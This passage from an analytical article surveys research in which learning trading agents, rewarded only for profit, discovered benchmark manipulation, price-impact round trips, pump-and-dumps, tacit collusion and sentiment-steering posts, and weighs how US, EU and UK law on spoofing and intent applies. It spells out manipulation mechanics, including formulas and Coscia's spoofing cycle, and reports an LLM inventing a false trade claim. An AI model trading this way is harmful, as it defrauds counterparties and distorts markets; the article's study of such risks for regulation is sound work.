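where *h* is 40 if it gains from a higher benchmark and −40 if it gains from a lower one. The researchers wrote its strategy by hand. It chooses a price as an ordinary trader would and then shifts that price by a fixed amount in the direction that helps the contract. They offered it five shifts, from 0 to 5,000. It settled on 2,500 in all three kinds of market they tried, whether it wanted the benchmark to rise or fall. When it wanted a rise, it was therefore willing to pay 1,500 to 2,500 more than it thought a unit was worth.

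This result could not show that an algorithm would discover the strategy, because the researchers had supplied it. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied hand-written manipulators alongside agents that learned their strategies through deep RL, which stores what an agent learns in neural networks. Rauterberg (2025) describes the project, on which Wellman and Michael Barr also worked, in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*. The agents were rewarded for profit, including profit on the contract, and nobody told them to influence the benchmark.

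The researchers used two training methods. A deep Q-network estimates the value of each action on a fixed list and picks the best. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) lets the agent choose any number within a range, such as a price or a quantity. One network proposes the action and another estimates the reward that will follow. Trained independently, both agents learned to trade heavily at a loss because the contract gained more than the trades cost. Rauterberg thinks a person who intentionally traded this way would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation.

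Shearer and colleagues' hand-written rule adds the same amount to every price, whatever the state of the market. They had suggested improving it by making it respond to market conditions, which a learned policy can do. But the manipulation had the same winners and losers in the 2019 simulations and in the later ones that included learned strategies. The manipulator gained, and so did the ordinary traders, because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. The people on the other side of benchmark contracts lost, though they may never have traded in the market.

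This is nearly the reverse of Byrd's spoofing experiment, in which the traders who read the order book lost millions of dollars a day. Rauterberg points out that the other traders here have no incentive to report the manipulator unless they hold contracts of their own. The market still works less well, because the manipulator's generous prices lead people to take positions that would not otherwise suit them.

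The behaviour depends on including the contract in the reward. If *h* is zero, pushing the price up only costs the agent money, so it has no reason to learn to do it. If *h* changes sign, the agent has a reason to push the price down instead. Two copies of the same learning program could therefore learn to push the price in opposite directions in the same market because of a contract that doesn't appear in the order book. A developer can prevent this by rewarding the agent for its trading profit alone, but then the agent can't help a firm that has promised to sell shares at the closing price manage the risk of that promise.

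The experiments are strong evidence that a profit-seeking agent will find this strategy when it is available, especially since agents trained with two different methods found it. They show less clearly how often it is available. The 2019 simulations gave the manipulator a contract four times as large as the biggest position it could hold in the market, and Shearer and colleagues note that many real benchmarks use more complex calculations than a simple average, which could make them easier or harder to move.

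### Buying slowly and selling at once

Tsaknaki and colleagues removed the outside contract and asked whether an agent could profit from its own market impact alone. Their agent must make a *round trip*, starting and finishing with no shares, so it can't profit simply by holding an asset that happens to rise. If some round trip has a positive expected profit purely because of how trades move prices, the market contains a *dynamic arbitrage*. Financial mathematicians also call this "price manipulation", a term that describes the source of the profit and doesn't settle whether the trading is illegal.

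In their model, a purchase of *v* units has two effects:

new price = old price + θ × *v*^δ + random noise

price paid = old price + κ × *v*

A purchase has a permanent impact, which raises the price for everyone afterwards, and a temporary impact, which adds a cost to that purchase only. Sales have the same effects in the opposite direction. The exponent δ determines how the price responds to the size of a trade. The price moves in proportion to size if δ is 1, but small trades move it by more than their share if δ is lower. Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ at 0.1, so a purchase one tenth as large still moves the price 79% as far, while its temporary cost, which depends on the square of the size, falls to 1%. Many small purchases can therefore push the price up cheaply.

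Suppose the trader buys α units in each of *n* steps and then sells all *n*α units at once. Each purchase raises the price by θα^δ. The first purchase happens before any rise and the last after *n* − 1 rises, so the average unit costs (*n* − 1)/2 rises more than the starting price. The sale comes after all *n* rises. The trader therefore gains (*n* + 1)/2 rises on each of the *n*α units, before temporary costs. Those costs are κα² for each of the *n* purchases and κ*n*²α² for the sale. Subtracting them gives

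expected gain = *n*(*n* + 1)α² × (θα^(δ−1)/2 − κ)

The sale pushes the price down too, but its permanent effect arrives after the trader has finished.

Only the last bracket can be negative, so the scheme works only when that bracket is positive. With the values in the paper (θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003, δ = 0.1), this happens when α is below about 0.137 units. The best size is about 0.07, which gives an expected gain of about 0.0005 in the model's units of money over the paper's 21 steps (20 purchases and one sale). If δ is 1, the bracket equals 0.00005 − 0.0003, which is negative whatever the trader does, so the same scheme always loses.

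The profit also varies greatly across intermediate values of δ. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the scheme's best expected gain by a factor of about fifty. Selling more gradually helps, because one large sale has a high temporary cost. According to the paper's formulas, buying for 18 steps and selling over the last three roughly doubles the gain.

### Can an agent find the round trip without knowing the model?

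Even when a profitable round trip exists, a trader may not be able to find it, because the trader doesn't know θ, κ or δ, and random price movements hide them. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of dealing with this.

The model-based method is given the correct equations and estimates the three parameters from records of 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each traded at a constant pace. It then calculates the best strategy from these estimates. The RL agent isn't given the equations. Its only inputs are its inventory, the time and the current price, and it can buy or sell up to 15 units at each step. It learns by DDPG over 500 practice runs. The researchers then tested each strategy in 1,000 new simulations, at three levels of volatility (the size of the random price movements). They compared the results with those of two further strategies that used the true parameters.

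| Strategy | Low volatility (0.002) | Medium volatility (0.003) | High volatility (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy with two trading speeds, true parameters | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Best strategy found numerically, true parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Model-based, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Model-based, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| RL agent, 500 practice runs | 5 | 5 | 11 |

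*Average profit per round trip, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money.*

At medium volatility, the RL agent did better than the model-based method, even when that method had ten times as much data. The model-based method's average profit of 1 is effectively zero. When the researchers repeated its estimation and testing 100 times, the result differed significantly from zero in only 5% of the repetitions, about what chance would produce. The method did poorly because it overestimated δ, which had a true value of 0.1. Its estimate was 0.79 with 500 orders and 0.48 with 5,000. A trader who relies on those estimates badly misjudges how the price responds to small purchases.

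At low volatility, 5,000 orders were enough to bring the estimate down to 0.15, and the model-based method earned more than twice as much as the RL agent. With only 500 orders, the model-based method still lost heavily.

No method was demonstrably profitable at high volatility. The positive averages in the last column are not statistically distinguishable from zero, even for the strategies that used the true parameters. The RL agent's average profit was 11, but it varied so much between runs that it would take about 6,000 round trips to rule out luck. This matters because the high level is the realistic one, based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The researchers chose the other two levels to see what would happen in a calmer market.

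The RL agent also has an advantage in this comparison that isn't reflected in the sample sizes. The model-based method learns from ordinary orders it didn't choose, whereas the RL agent uses its 500 runs to experiment with the strategy it is trying to learn. In a real market, those experiments would cost money, and other traders might respond to them.

The reward and the rules also shaped much of the strategy. In the reward as Tsaknaki and colleagues write it, each purchase adds its market value and each sale subtracts it, whereas a real trader pays cash to buy and receives cash from selling. They connect this to the agent's habit of buying throughout the first 20 steps. The agent then had to sell in the last step because the rules required it to finish with no shares. When they reversed the sign of the price term to match the cash, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, which is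 the mirror image of the original strategy and has the same expected profit.

On its own, the agent mainly learned how much to trade at each step. This was still an important part of the problem, because it could buy up to 15 units and steady purchases of more than 0.137 lose money. At low and medium volatility, its average profit matches the 0.0005 that the formula gives for buying at the best steady rate and then making a single sale.

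The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an RL agent can find profitable sizes for a manipulative round trip from limited experience, if the market rewards one and isn't too noisy. It is less certain whether real markets reward such round trips. Trades generally move prices in the curved way the model assumes, but the studies that Tsaknaki and colleagues cite for this measure the immediate reaction to individual trades. In the model, that reaction lasts until the end of the round trip. The researchers suggest testing impact that fades with time. If the effect of the early purchases faded before the sale, the round trip would be less profitable.

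### Leading trend followers

A trader can also profit from a round trip by getting other people to keep pushing the price up. Suppose every 100 shares bought raise the price by $1, and every 100 sold lower it by $1. A trader buys 100 shares at an average of $100.50, which raises the price from $100 to $101. Selling them immediately would bring in the same average price and earn nothing. But if trend followers see the rise and buy 200 shares, the price reaches $103. The trader then sells at an average of $102.50 and makes $200. The trend followers paid an average of $102, so they lose $2 a share if the price falls back to $100.

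Tsaknaki and colleagues describe an experiment by Takanobu Mizuta, published in 2020, in which a genetic algorithm found a pump-and-dump of this kind. A genetic algorithm tests many candidate strategies, keeps the more successful ones, and combines or alters them to produce the next set. Mizuta ran it in an artificial market with trend followers, whose reactions to its trades created the feedback it learned to exploit. A developer would therefore not avoid the problem just by choosing a method other than RL, because any method that searches for profitable strategies and tests them against trend followers could find the same manipulation.

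As with spoofing, the result depends on who else is in the market. But trend followers react to prices, so hiding the order book from them would not protect them. The trader's purchases are also real, and someone who buys early because they correctly expect others to follow may look much like this trader, at least until they sell.

### Agents that learn not to compete

When several learning agents trade in the same market, their profits can also rise because they stop competing with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators who use RL to trade on private information about an asset. The speculators learned to earn more than they would under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

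Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. If both buy aggressively, the price soon approaches $110, leaving little profit. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and they earn more together. But each is tempted to buy faster than the other, so some mechanism must keep both patient. Dou and colleagues identify two such mechanisms, and which one appears depends on how noisy the market is.

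In a market with little noise, the agents use price-trigger strategies. They trade cautiously as long as the price moves no more than it would if everyone were cautious. A larger movement suggests that somebody has traded too heavily, and triggers a period of aggressive trading that makes everyone worse off. The threat of this period removes the benefit of cheating. An agent only has to learn that trading heavily now tends to precede low rewards later.

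In a noisy market, the agents can't tell cheating from chance, so this mechanism breaks down. The other mechanism comes from a flaw in learning, which Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, calls "over-pruning". An agent tries an aggressive trade, loses money through bad luck, and lowers its estimate of that action's value. It then rarely tries the action again, so the estimate stays too low. Overestimates don't last, because the agent keeps using the action and soon corrects them. If all the agents give up on aggressive trading, they end up behaving like a cartel. Goldstein labels the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

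Collusion is a different wrong from manipulation. A manipulator's trades push the price somewhere it would not otherwise go, or give other people a false picture of the market. The colluding speculators do harm by holding back trades that would have brought the price closer to the asset's true value. Goldstein reports that this makes prices less informative and the market less liquid. Because the harm comes from several speculators holding back together, an investigator who looked at one agent's orders would see only a speculator trading slowly to avoid revealing information, which is not wrong on its own.

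The legal difficulty is similar, however. Collusion law usually requires an agreement and manipulation law often requires intent, but learning agents can cause the harm without either.

### Planning a bubble together

Research that Knowledge at Wharton described in October 2026 combines collusion with the exploitation of trend followers. It examines AI planning, in which an agent considers how its actions now will change the situations it faces later. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* outlines the model, which has three kinds of trader. A few well-informed speculators have enough market power to affect the price. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but only up to a limit.

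The speculators may coordinate over time by buying aggressively together to start a bubble, letting the positive-feedback investors extend it, and then selling together at the higher price. They can also do the reverse and profit from a fall. The limit on the arbitrageurs matters because, with unlimited money, they could sell into the rise and stop the bubble from growing.

In the earlier model, the speculators profit by trading less than competitors would. Here, they trade more than their information justifies and deliberately move the price away from the asset's value, which is much closer to open-market manipulation. According to Goldstein, the learning agents go beyond the "reactive" Q-learning of the earlier work and learn to coordinate on price paths that benefit them. A planning agent can accept a loss on today's purchases to profit from tomorrow's sales. Ordinary Q-learning agents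 can also do this to some extent, but planning agents explicitly account for how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market.

### Influencing traders through social media

All the strategies so far work through trades and prices. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave an RL agent another way to influence the market by connecting it to a language model that could write social media posts.

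At each step, the agent chooses two numbers. The first determines how many shares it buys or sells. The second, between −1 and 1, sets the mood of its next post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A program turns the second number into words and prompts a small Llama model to write as a stock analyst who feels that way. The agent's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value. The agent has no information about what the second number does, and the language model has none about the agent's holdings.

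The target is another program, which reads a sample of recent posts about once a minute, classifies each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. Both programs trade in a simulated exchange that replays real Nasdaq orders. Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could not post and 180 in which it could, covering eight stocks and an index fund over five days.

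When the agent could post, its average profit rose 50%, from about $533 to $803 a day. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities and fell for Google and Palantir. The program that read the posts lost 14% more than before. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to steer the other program's trades by controlling the mood of its posts.

That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers don't fully support it. The daily results varied by thousands of dollars. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the $270 increase is about $200, so chance could explain it. Both sets of trials used the same securities and days, so matching them by security and day might give a more precise comparison.

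It is also unclear where the money came from. The target's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, roughly 1% of what the agent gained. Nearly all the rest must have come from the replayed historical orders, which can't react. The agent might have used the target's trades to move the price and profit from those orders, but the profit figures alone can't confirm it. A more direct test would check whether the agent posted good news when it held shares and bad news when it had bet on a fall. Another would replace the moods it chose with random ones and see whether the extra profit disappeared.

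The agent may not perform as well on new data, either. Byrd tested the posting agent on the same periods of market data it had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, the trading agent averaged more than $500 on data it had trained on but only about $20 on a later part of the same day.

The posts show how such a system could produce false statements without anyone planning them. One post claimed that traders had sold 10,000 shares of Apple within minutes and accused somebody of running a pump-and-dump. The language model invented the sale while writing in the mood that the agent had requested. In a human scheme, the person who spreads the false story usually knows about the shares that will benefit from it. Here, the agent held the position and the language model wrote the story, and neither represented the whole scheme.

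## When does the law require intent?

In the United States, whether the law requires intent depends on which rule the regulator uses. Spoofing in futures markets requires an intent to cancel the order, but recklessness is enough under a broader rule against manipulative devices. The civil rules of the European Union and the United Kingdom focus on the signals and prices that trading produces, so regulators there can often act without proving intent.

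*Scienter* is the legal term for the state of mind that a claim requires, which can be intent or something weaker, such as recklessness. In *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts*, Scopino (2016) describes proof of a culpable mental state as critical to the CFTC's success, because many of the agency's civil claims depend on it.

### The futures ban on spoofing

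Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The trader must intend to cancel but need not intend to mislead. In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC refused the industry's request to require manipulative intent because the statute doesn't require it. A partial fill doesn't automatically excuse an order, and a single instance can be a violation if the trader had the prohibited intent. The ban doesn't cover negligent or reckless trading, or cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

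Under this definition, a regulator doesn't have to show that anybody thought about how other traders would react. But it must show that somebody intended to cancel the order when it was placed, which is difficult with a learning agent. It is even harder with Cartea and colleagues' market maker, because its large orders sometimes raise its expected reward when they are filled. A firm that ran such an agent could say, with some truth, that it was happy for the orders to fill.

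### How the court inferred Michael Coscia's intent

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, gives the fullest account of how to prove this intent. After Coscia settled with the CFTC, prosecutors brought criminal charges, and a jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud. The court upheld the convictions and his three-year prison sentence.

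Coscia commissioned two programs from the programmer Jeremiah Park and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one cycle, the software offered to sell five copper contracts at 32755, in the exchange's price units, when the market price was lower. It then posted large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand appear to be rising, and the five contracts sold at 32755. Next, it bid 32750 for five contracts and posted orders to sell 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. The price fell, and the software bought its five contracts at 32750 and immediately cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Over tens of thousands of repetitions, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

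Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

- a set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds;
- part of a large order had traded;
- all of the small order had traded.

The second trigger is probably the most revealing, because a trader who wants to buy fifty contracts has no obvious reason to cancel the rest after buying the first few. Coscia put no similar limits on the small orders. When the CFTC asked him why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

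The order records showed that the software had worked as Park described:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
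| Average order size relative to average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia argued that his orders were real, that anyone could have traded against them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The court replied that a rational jury could infer the intent to cancel from the evidence as a whole, even if no single piece necessarily proved spoofing. It contrasted Coscia's orders with legitimate ones that also carry instructions to cancel. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order, for example, wants it to trade, even though it is cancelled if it can't be filled completely and immediately. The court reasoned that honest traders cancel because of something that happens after they place the order, whereas Coscia intended from the start to cancel every large order.

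This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because Coscia's three triggers were also events that happened after the order. But they left almost no circumstances in which a large order could trade in full, since the timer would run out even if nothing else happened.

If an RL agent had produced the same orders, the prosecution would still have had the figures in the table, but no cancellation triggers written by a person and no programmer to recall the word "decoy". Coscia's own explanation is the closest thing in the evidence to a learned policy. He said he had watched the screen and noticed that in a lopsided market "there was more of a tendency for trading to occur". An agent that learns from order-book imbalance picks up the same pattern. The jury didn't have to accept Coscia's explanation as innocent, because it had Park's testimony about what the software was for.

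The court also relied on the intent requirement to reject Coscia's claim that the ban was so vague that prosecutors could enforce it arbitrarily. It answered that prosecutors could charge only people they believed a jury would find had intended to cancel their orders. A criminal ban on spoofing without that requirement would therefore need some other clear limit.

### Futures rules that accept recklessness

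The CFTC can also use a broader rule, Rule 180.1, which prohibits "intentionally or recklessly" using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud. When it adopted the rule in 2011, the CFTC defined recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that the person can hardly have failed to realise what they were doing. The CFTC doesn't have to prove actual knowledge, but negligence and honest mistakes aren't enough. The law firm Clifford Chance argues that the rule's wording lends itself to a looser reading of scienter than the securities law on which Congress modelled the underlying statute, so a defendant would probably dispute what counts as reckless.

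Proof of recklessness can replace proof of intent, but the regulator must still show that the conduct was manipulative or deceptive. This is easier to show for sham orders than for real trades.

Rule 180.2 covers price manipulation without fraud and is stricter. The CFTC must prove four things:

1. the accused could influence market prices;
2. the accused specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand;
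3. the price was artificial;
4. the accused caused it.

The CFTC kept the requirement of specific intent here to avoid prohibiting legitimate trading. A large honest purchase can move a price a long way, and little except the buyer's purpose may distinguish it from manipulation that involves no fraud.

Dodd-Frank also prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period, when the market sets the settlement price. This rule could apply to the agents in Shearer and Rauterberg's experiments, which learned to trade at a loss to move a benchmark. The CFTC interprets the closing period to include times when prices in the market for the physical commodity help settle a futures contract. Its guidance also covers a trader who builds a large position just before that period. A substantial effect on the settlement price does not by itself violate the rule. But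 a developer who rewards an agent for moving that price and never checks how it trades near the close is taking an obvious risk.

### Securities law and the manipulative act

The main prohibition on manipulation in stock markets is Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the rule under it, Rule 10b-5. Under the Southern District of New York's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al* (2017), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must prove both a manipulative act, which is market activity aimed at deceiving investors about how others value a security, and scienter, which is a culpable state of mind. In the Second Circuit, which includes New York, an extreme departure from ordinary care is enough for scienter. Unlike a private investor who sues, the SEC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the deception or lost money.

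Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of transactions that moves a price, or creates the appearance of active trading, "for the purpose of inducing" others to trade. The provision requires a manipulative motive, though courts usually infer one from the circumstances. In one case, a judge rejected the argument that orders which never trade can't count as transactions.

Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act does not require scienter. It prohibits a course of business that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser", and in practice the SEC proves negligence. The provision covers only offers and sales, but a spoofing agent's trades include sales at prices raised by its own sham bids. Section 17(a)(3) may be the best fit in US securities law for an agent that spoofs without anyone having intended it to. However, no court in the cases discussed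 here had to decide whether a learned policy can "operate as a fraud" when no person set out to deceive.

### Can a real trade be manipulative?

Sham orders involve deception because they signal a wish to trade that the trader doesn't have. The benchmark and round-trip strategies use real trades, and American courts disagree about what makes such trades unlawful.

In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), prosecutors claimed that John Mulheren had bought 75,000 shares of Gulf + Western to push the price up to $45, so that another investor could sell a large stake at that price. The Second Circuit had misgivings about the theory that buying purely to move a price is a crime. It assumed the theory was right but overturned the conviction because the evidence didn't show that Mulheren had bought the shares only to move the price.

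The same court returned to the question in *ATSI v. Shaar Fund* (2007), in which a company accused investors of driving down its share price by short selling. The court held that short selling isn't manipulative unless the seller combines it with something else that creates a false impression of how the market values the stock. But plaintiffs can cite the court's statement that sometimes "scienter is the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation".

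The federal appeals court in Washington went further in *Koch v. SEC* (2015). Donald Koch, an investment adviser, had bought shares just before the close to make his clients' holdings appear more valuable. The purchases were real, but the court treated his manipulative purpose as enough. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), by contrast, the appeals court in Philadelphia had required both a manipulative purpose and either inaccurate information or a false impression of market activity.

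*Lek* is closer to *Koch*. The SEC accused a trading firm, Avalon, of layering and of trading shares at a loss to move the prices of options, on which it made a larger profit. Avalon's broker, Lek Securities, argued that live orders that anyone could accept can't send a false signal. The judge held that orders in an open market can be manipulative, and pointed to the pattern of trading and the allegations of intent. The Southern District of New York rejected the same argument again before the trial. A jury then found Avalon and its two principals liable, and each had to pay $7.5 million in penalties. The Second Circuit affirmed the judgment (SEC, 2022).

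Neil Phillips, a hedge fund manager, is the closest human counterpart to the agents that learned to manipulate a benchmark. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025) concerns an option that paid his fund $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand before a certain date. With a week left and the rate near 12.58, he told a banker that he aimed to "trade thru" 12.50. He sold $725 million in less than an hour, in the middle of the night during the Christmas holiday, when few others were trading. As soon as the rate touched 12.499, he told the banker to stop.

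Phillips's expert witness offered an innocent explanation, that Phillips was buying rand to replace the currency exposure the fund would lose when the option paid out. But the jury had recordings and messages in which Phillips discussed triggering the option, and it convicted him of commodities fraud. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction and found no error in the trial judge's refusal to make the jury decide whether the exchange rate was artificial. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That refusal isn't a ruling on the case, though Lambert (2026), in *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*, takes it as full support for the judgment. In his petition, Phillips (2026) also disputed the link between the option and the United States, which is a separate matter from whether real trades can be fraudulent.

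Other prosecutions over real trades have failed for reasons that had little to do with intent. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who bought a cryptocurrency token on several exchanges to inflate the value of a related position, then borrowed against that position. He did the same in reverse and borrowed over $100 million in all. The judge found that he had manipulated the price but threw out the manipulation and commodities fraud convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. The judge also acquitted him of wire fraud because the lending platform had no rule against what he did, so he had told it nothing false.

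These cases are hard to apply to a learning agent because the courts most willing to condemn real trades rely on the trader's purpose. If a learned policy had made Phillips's trades and nobody at the fund had discussed the option, the prosecution would not have had the evidence it used to rebut his expert. The fund could have said that its agent was replacing exposure, and there might have been no message to contradict it.

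### The European and British approach

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation starts from the effect of an order or trade. Either is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price. The article specifically covers placing and cancelling orders by algorithm. Under an annex, authorities are to consider, among other things, whether orders change the visible order book and are removed before they trade. The UK kept this regime, with modifications, when it left the EU.

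None of this requires proof of intent. In *Winterflood Securities v Financial Services Authority* (2010), the English Court of Appeal had similarly held, under an earlier British statute, that the regulator didn't have to prove a purpose to mislead. In *IMC Securities* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held, under the regulation's predecessor, that a price can be artificial without staying so for any minimum time. This matters for agents that trade in fractions of a second.

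Article 12 also gives traders a defence if they can establish both that they had legitimate reasons for their conduct and that it conformed with an accepted market practice, meaning one that the national regulator has formally approved. The first condition makes purpose relevant again, but the burden of proof is on the trader. The second condition makes the defence very narrow. The few practices that EU regulators have approved mainly concern brokers who support trading in a company's own shares, so most firms that run trading agents couldn't use the defence however good their reasons were.

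Purpose matters more in deciding whether a signal was false. An honest market maker who cancels a large bid because of bad news may have influenced other traders as much as a spoofer. If the law banned every order that influenced others and was then cancelled, honest market making would be illegal. The market maker's signal is true because it was willing to buy when it displayed the bid. The European Commission's delegated regulation makes the connection explicit by describing spoofing orders as ones the trader does not intend to execute.

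So purpose still matters under European law, but the question is easier for a regulator. The regulator can argue that the displayed size was misleading because the agent almost never let such orders trade, and it doesn't have to identify a person who planned this. The firm would then have to explain convincingly what the orders were for. Saying that they raised the agent's expected profit would be a weak explanation, since they may have done so because other traders misread them.

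Intent matters more in criminal law. The EU's separate directive on criminal sanctions for market abuse requires member states to criminalise manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional. The UK did not take part in that directive, but its Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to create a false or misleading impression. The person must intend to create the impression, though recklessness about whether it is false can be enough if they also intend to profit from it.

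### One learned policy under each rule

Suppose a firm deploys an agent like Byrd's profit-only learner, which posts large bids, sells its stock, and then withdraws the bids. The agent trades futures or shares, depending on the rule. The table gives a rough judgement of whether the firm or someone in it has broken each rule in three cases. In the first, people designed the spoofing. In the second, they foresaw it and let it run. In the third, nobody foresaw it.

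| Rule | Designed | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| US futures ban on spoofing | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Yes | Probably | Only if reckless |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Yes, if the price was artificial | Arguable | No |
| Securities Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Probably | Only if reckless |
| Securities Act Section 17(a)(3), for sales | Yes | Probably | Possibly, if negligent |
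| EU and UK civil rules | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| EU and UK criminal law | Yes | Arguable | No |

Cases where the developer designed the agent to manipulate the market are easy to decide under every rule. A developer who shaped the reward to encourage sham orders is in much the same position as Coscia, even though the agent worked out the details.

Lawyers would spend most of their time on the foreseen case, in which a developer sees an agent spoof in testing and deploys it anyway. That should usually satisfy the rules that accept recklessness. Under the spoofing ban, it depends on whether running a program that one knows will cancel orders counts as intending to cancel them. Coscia's software also cancelled his orders for him, but he had asked for software that would. A developer who merely accepted what training produced could argue that knowledge is not intent. The argument seems weak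 if the cancellations make the strategy profitable and the developer deployed it for the profit, but the CFTC's guidance doesn't settle the point.

US law is much less effective against spoofing that nobody foresaw. Ignorance is a defence under most of the rules unless it was reckless, and what counts as reckless will change as warnings accumulate. A firm would now have a hard time pleading ignorance if it trained an agent on profit alone, in a simulator whose traders react to the order book, and never looked at the orders the agent placed.

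EU and UK regulators could still bring a civil case, because the order belongs to the firm and the signal may be misleading regardless of what the firm knew. The firm's knowledge would then mainly affect the penalty, since the EU regulation requires authorities to consider the offender's degree of responsibility.

### After the first alert

An alert from an exchange or the firm's own surveillance can turn an unforeseen case into a foreseen one. The alert doesn't prove manipulation, because surveillance systems raise false alarms and honest market makers produce some of the same patterns. But if the firm keeps the agent running after the alert, it is choosing to do so with a reason to suspect manipulation.

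The Southern District of New York took the SEC's allegations in *Lek* as true for the purpose of its ruling. According to the complaint, the brokerage industry's self-regulator told Lek in September 2012 that Avalon's trading looked like layering. In July 2013, an exchange reported 1,700 instances in two days, and Lek then stopped sending Avalon's orders to that exchange and sent them to others. Lek's chief executive had earlier written to a trader that "regulators have argued that your trading strategy 'layering' is manipulative and illegal".

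Lek introduced an automatic control that blocked certain trading when a customer had far more orders on one side of the market than the other. The threshold was initially a difference of ten orders, but within a week Lek had raised it to 100 for Avalon. The judge held that the warnings, the weakened control and the services Lek provided were enough to support a claim that it had knowingly helped Avalon manipulate the market.

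A firm with a learning agent could make the same mistakes more innocently. Suppose a surveillance analyst closes a spoofing alert because the agent's developers say that nobody programmed it to spoof. That may be true, but the alert is about what the agent does. If the firm replays the orders, finds a good explanation in the news or the agent's inventory, and records its reasoning, it is unlikely to have been reckless, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong. If it finds that the agent cancels its large bids after every small sale, whether or not there is news, and does nothing, there is a strong case that it was reckless. Staff messages about what to do may also provide the evidence of intent that was missing when the firm first deployed the agent.

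The knowledge may be spread across the firm. A developer knows that the agent has learned to withdraw its large orders, an analyst has seen the alert, and a trader knows how much of the profit comes from the small sales. In its 2011 rulemaking, the CFTC noted that US courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can combine what different employees know to establish a company's state of mind. Some allow it, while others require at least one person to have the whole guilty state of mind. The CFTC declined to rule out the combined approach, partly because it gives companies a reason to maintain good internal communication. Under the stricter rule, a firm whose developers never talk to its surveillance staff may, perversely, be legally safer than one where they do.

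### Duties to supervise

A duty to supervise lets a regulator penalise a firm for running its trading carelessly, whether or not anyone meant to manipulate the market. In US futures markets, CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their staff and business diligently. Scopino examines how this applies to the employees who establish, monitor and maintain electronic trading platforms. Because the firm's duty is to supervise these employees, the regulator doesn't have to treat the software as having a mind.

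This route has worked against human spoofing. In November 2013, years before the jury's verdict against Avalon, a New York Stock Exchange hearing board found that Lek had failed to supervise and to maintain adequate risk controls for strategies that included spoofing and layering. US brokers with direct access to exchanges must also have controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with trading rules.

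Section 20(a) of the US Exchange Act makes those who control a wrongdoer liable as well, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The Southern District of New York does not require the controller to have had any particular state of mind. But someone under their control must first have broken the law, and an RL agent cannot do that because it is not a person. If no employee had the scienter needed for the original violation, the controller is not liable under Section 20(a).

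The EU's duties are more specific. Under the MiFID II directive and its accompanying rules, investment firms must test their trading algorithms before deployment, be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, and automatically monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation. The Market Abuse Regulation also requires firms that trade professionally to report suspicious orders to the regulator without delay. The UK has corresponding duties. A firm that never monitored its agent's orders would have broken these rules even if none of the orders were manipulative.

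The United States has no equally general duty to supervise. Regulation 166.3 binds only firms that register with the CFTC, and a firm that trades futures solely with its own money often doesn't have to register. During the 2011 rulemaking, an industry group asked the CFTC to require internal controls for trading algorithms, such as logs and notices of significant code changes. The CFTC declined because this was beyond the scope of the rules, but added that poor supervision could count as evidence of a violation. If an unregistered firm's agent learned to spoof while no one was monitoring it, the CFTC would have to argue that the failure to monitor was itself reckless.

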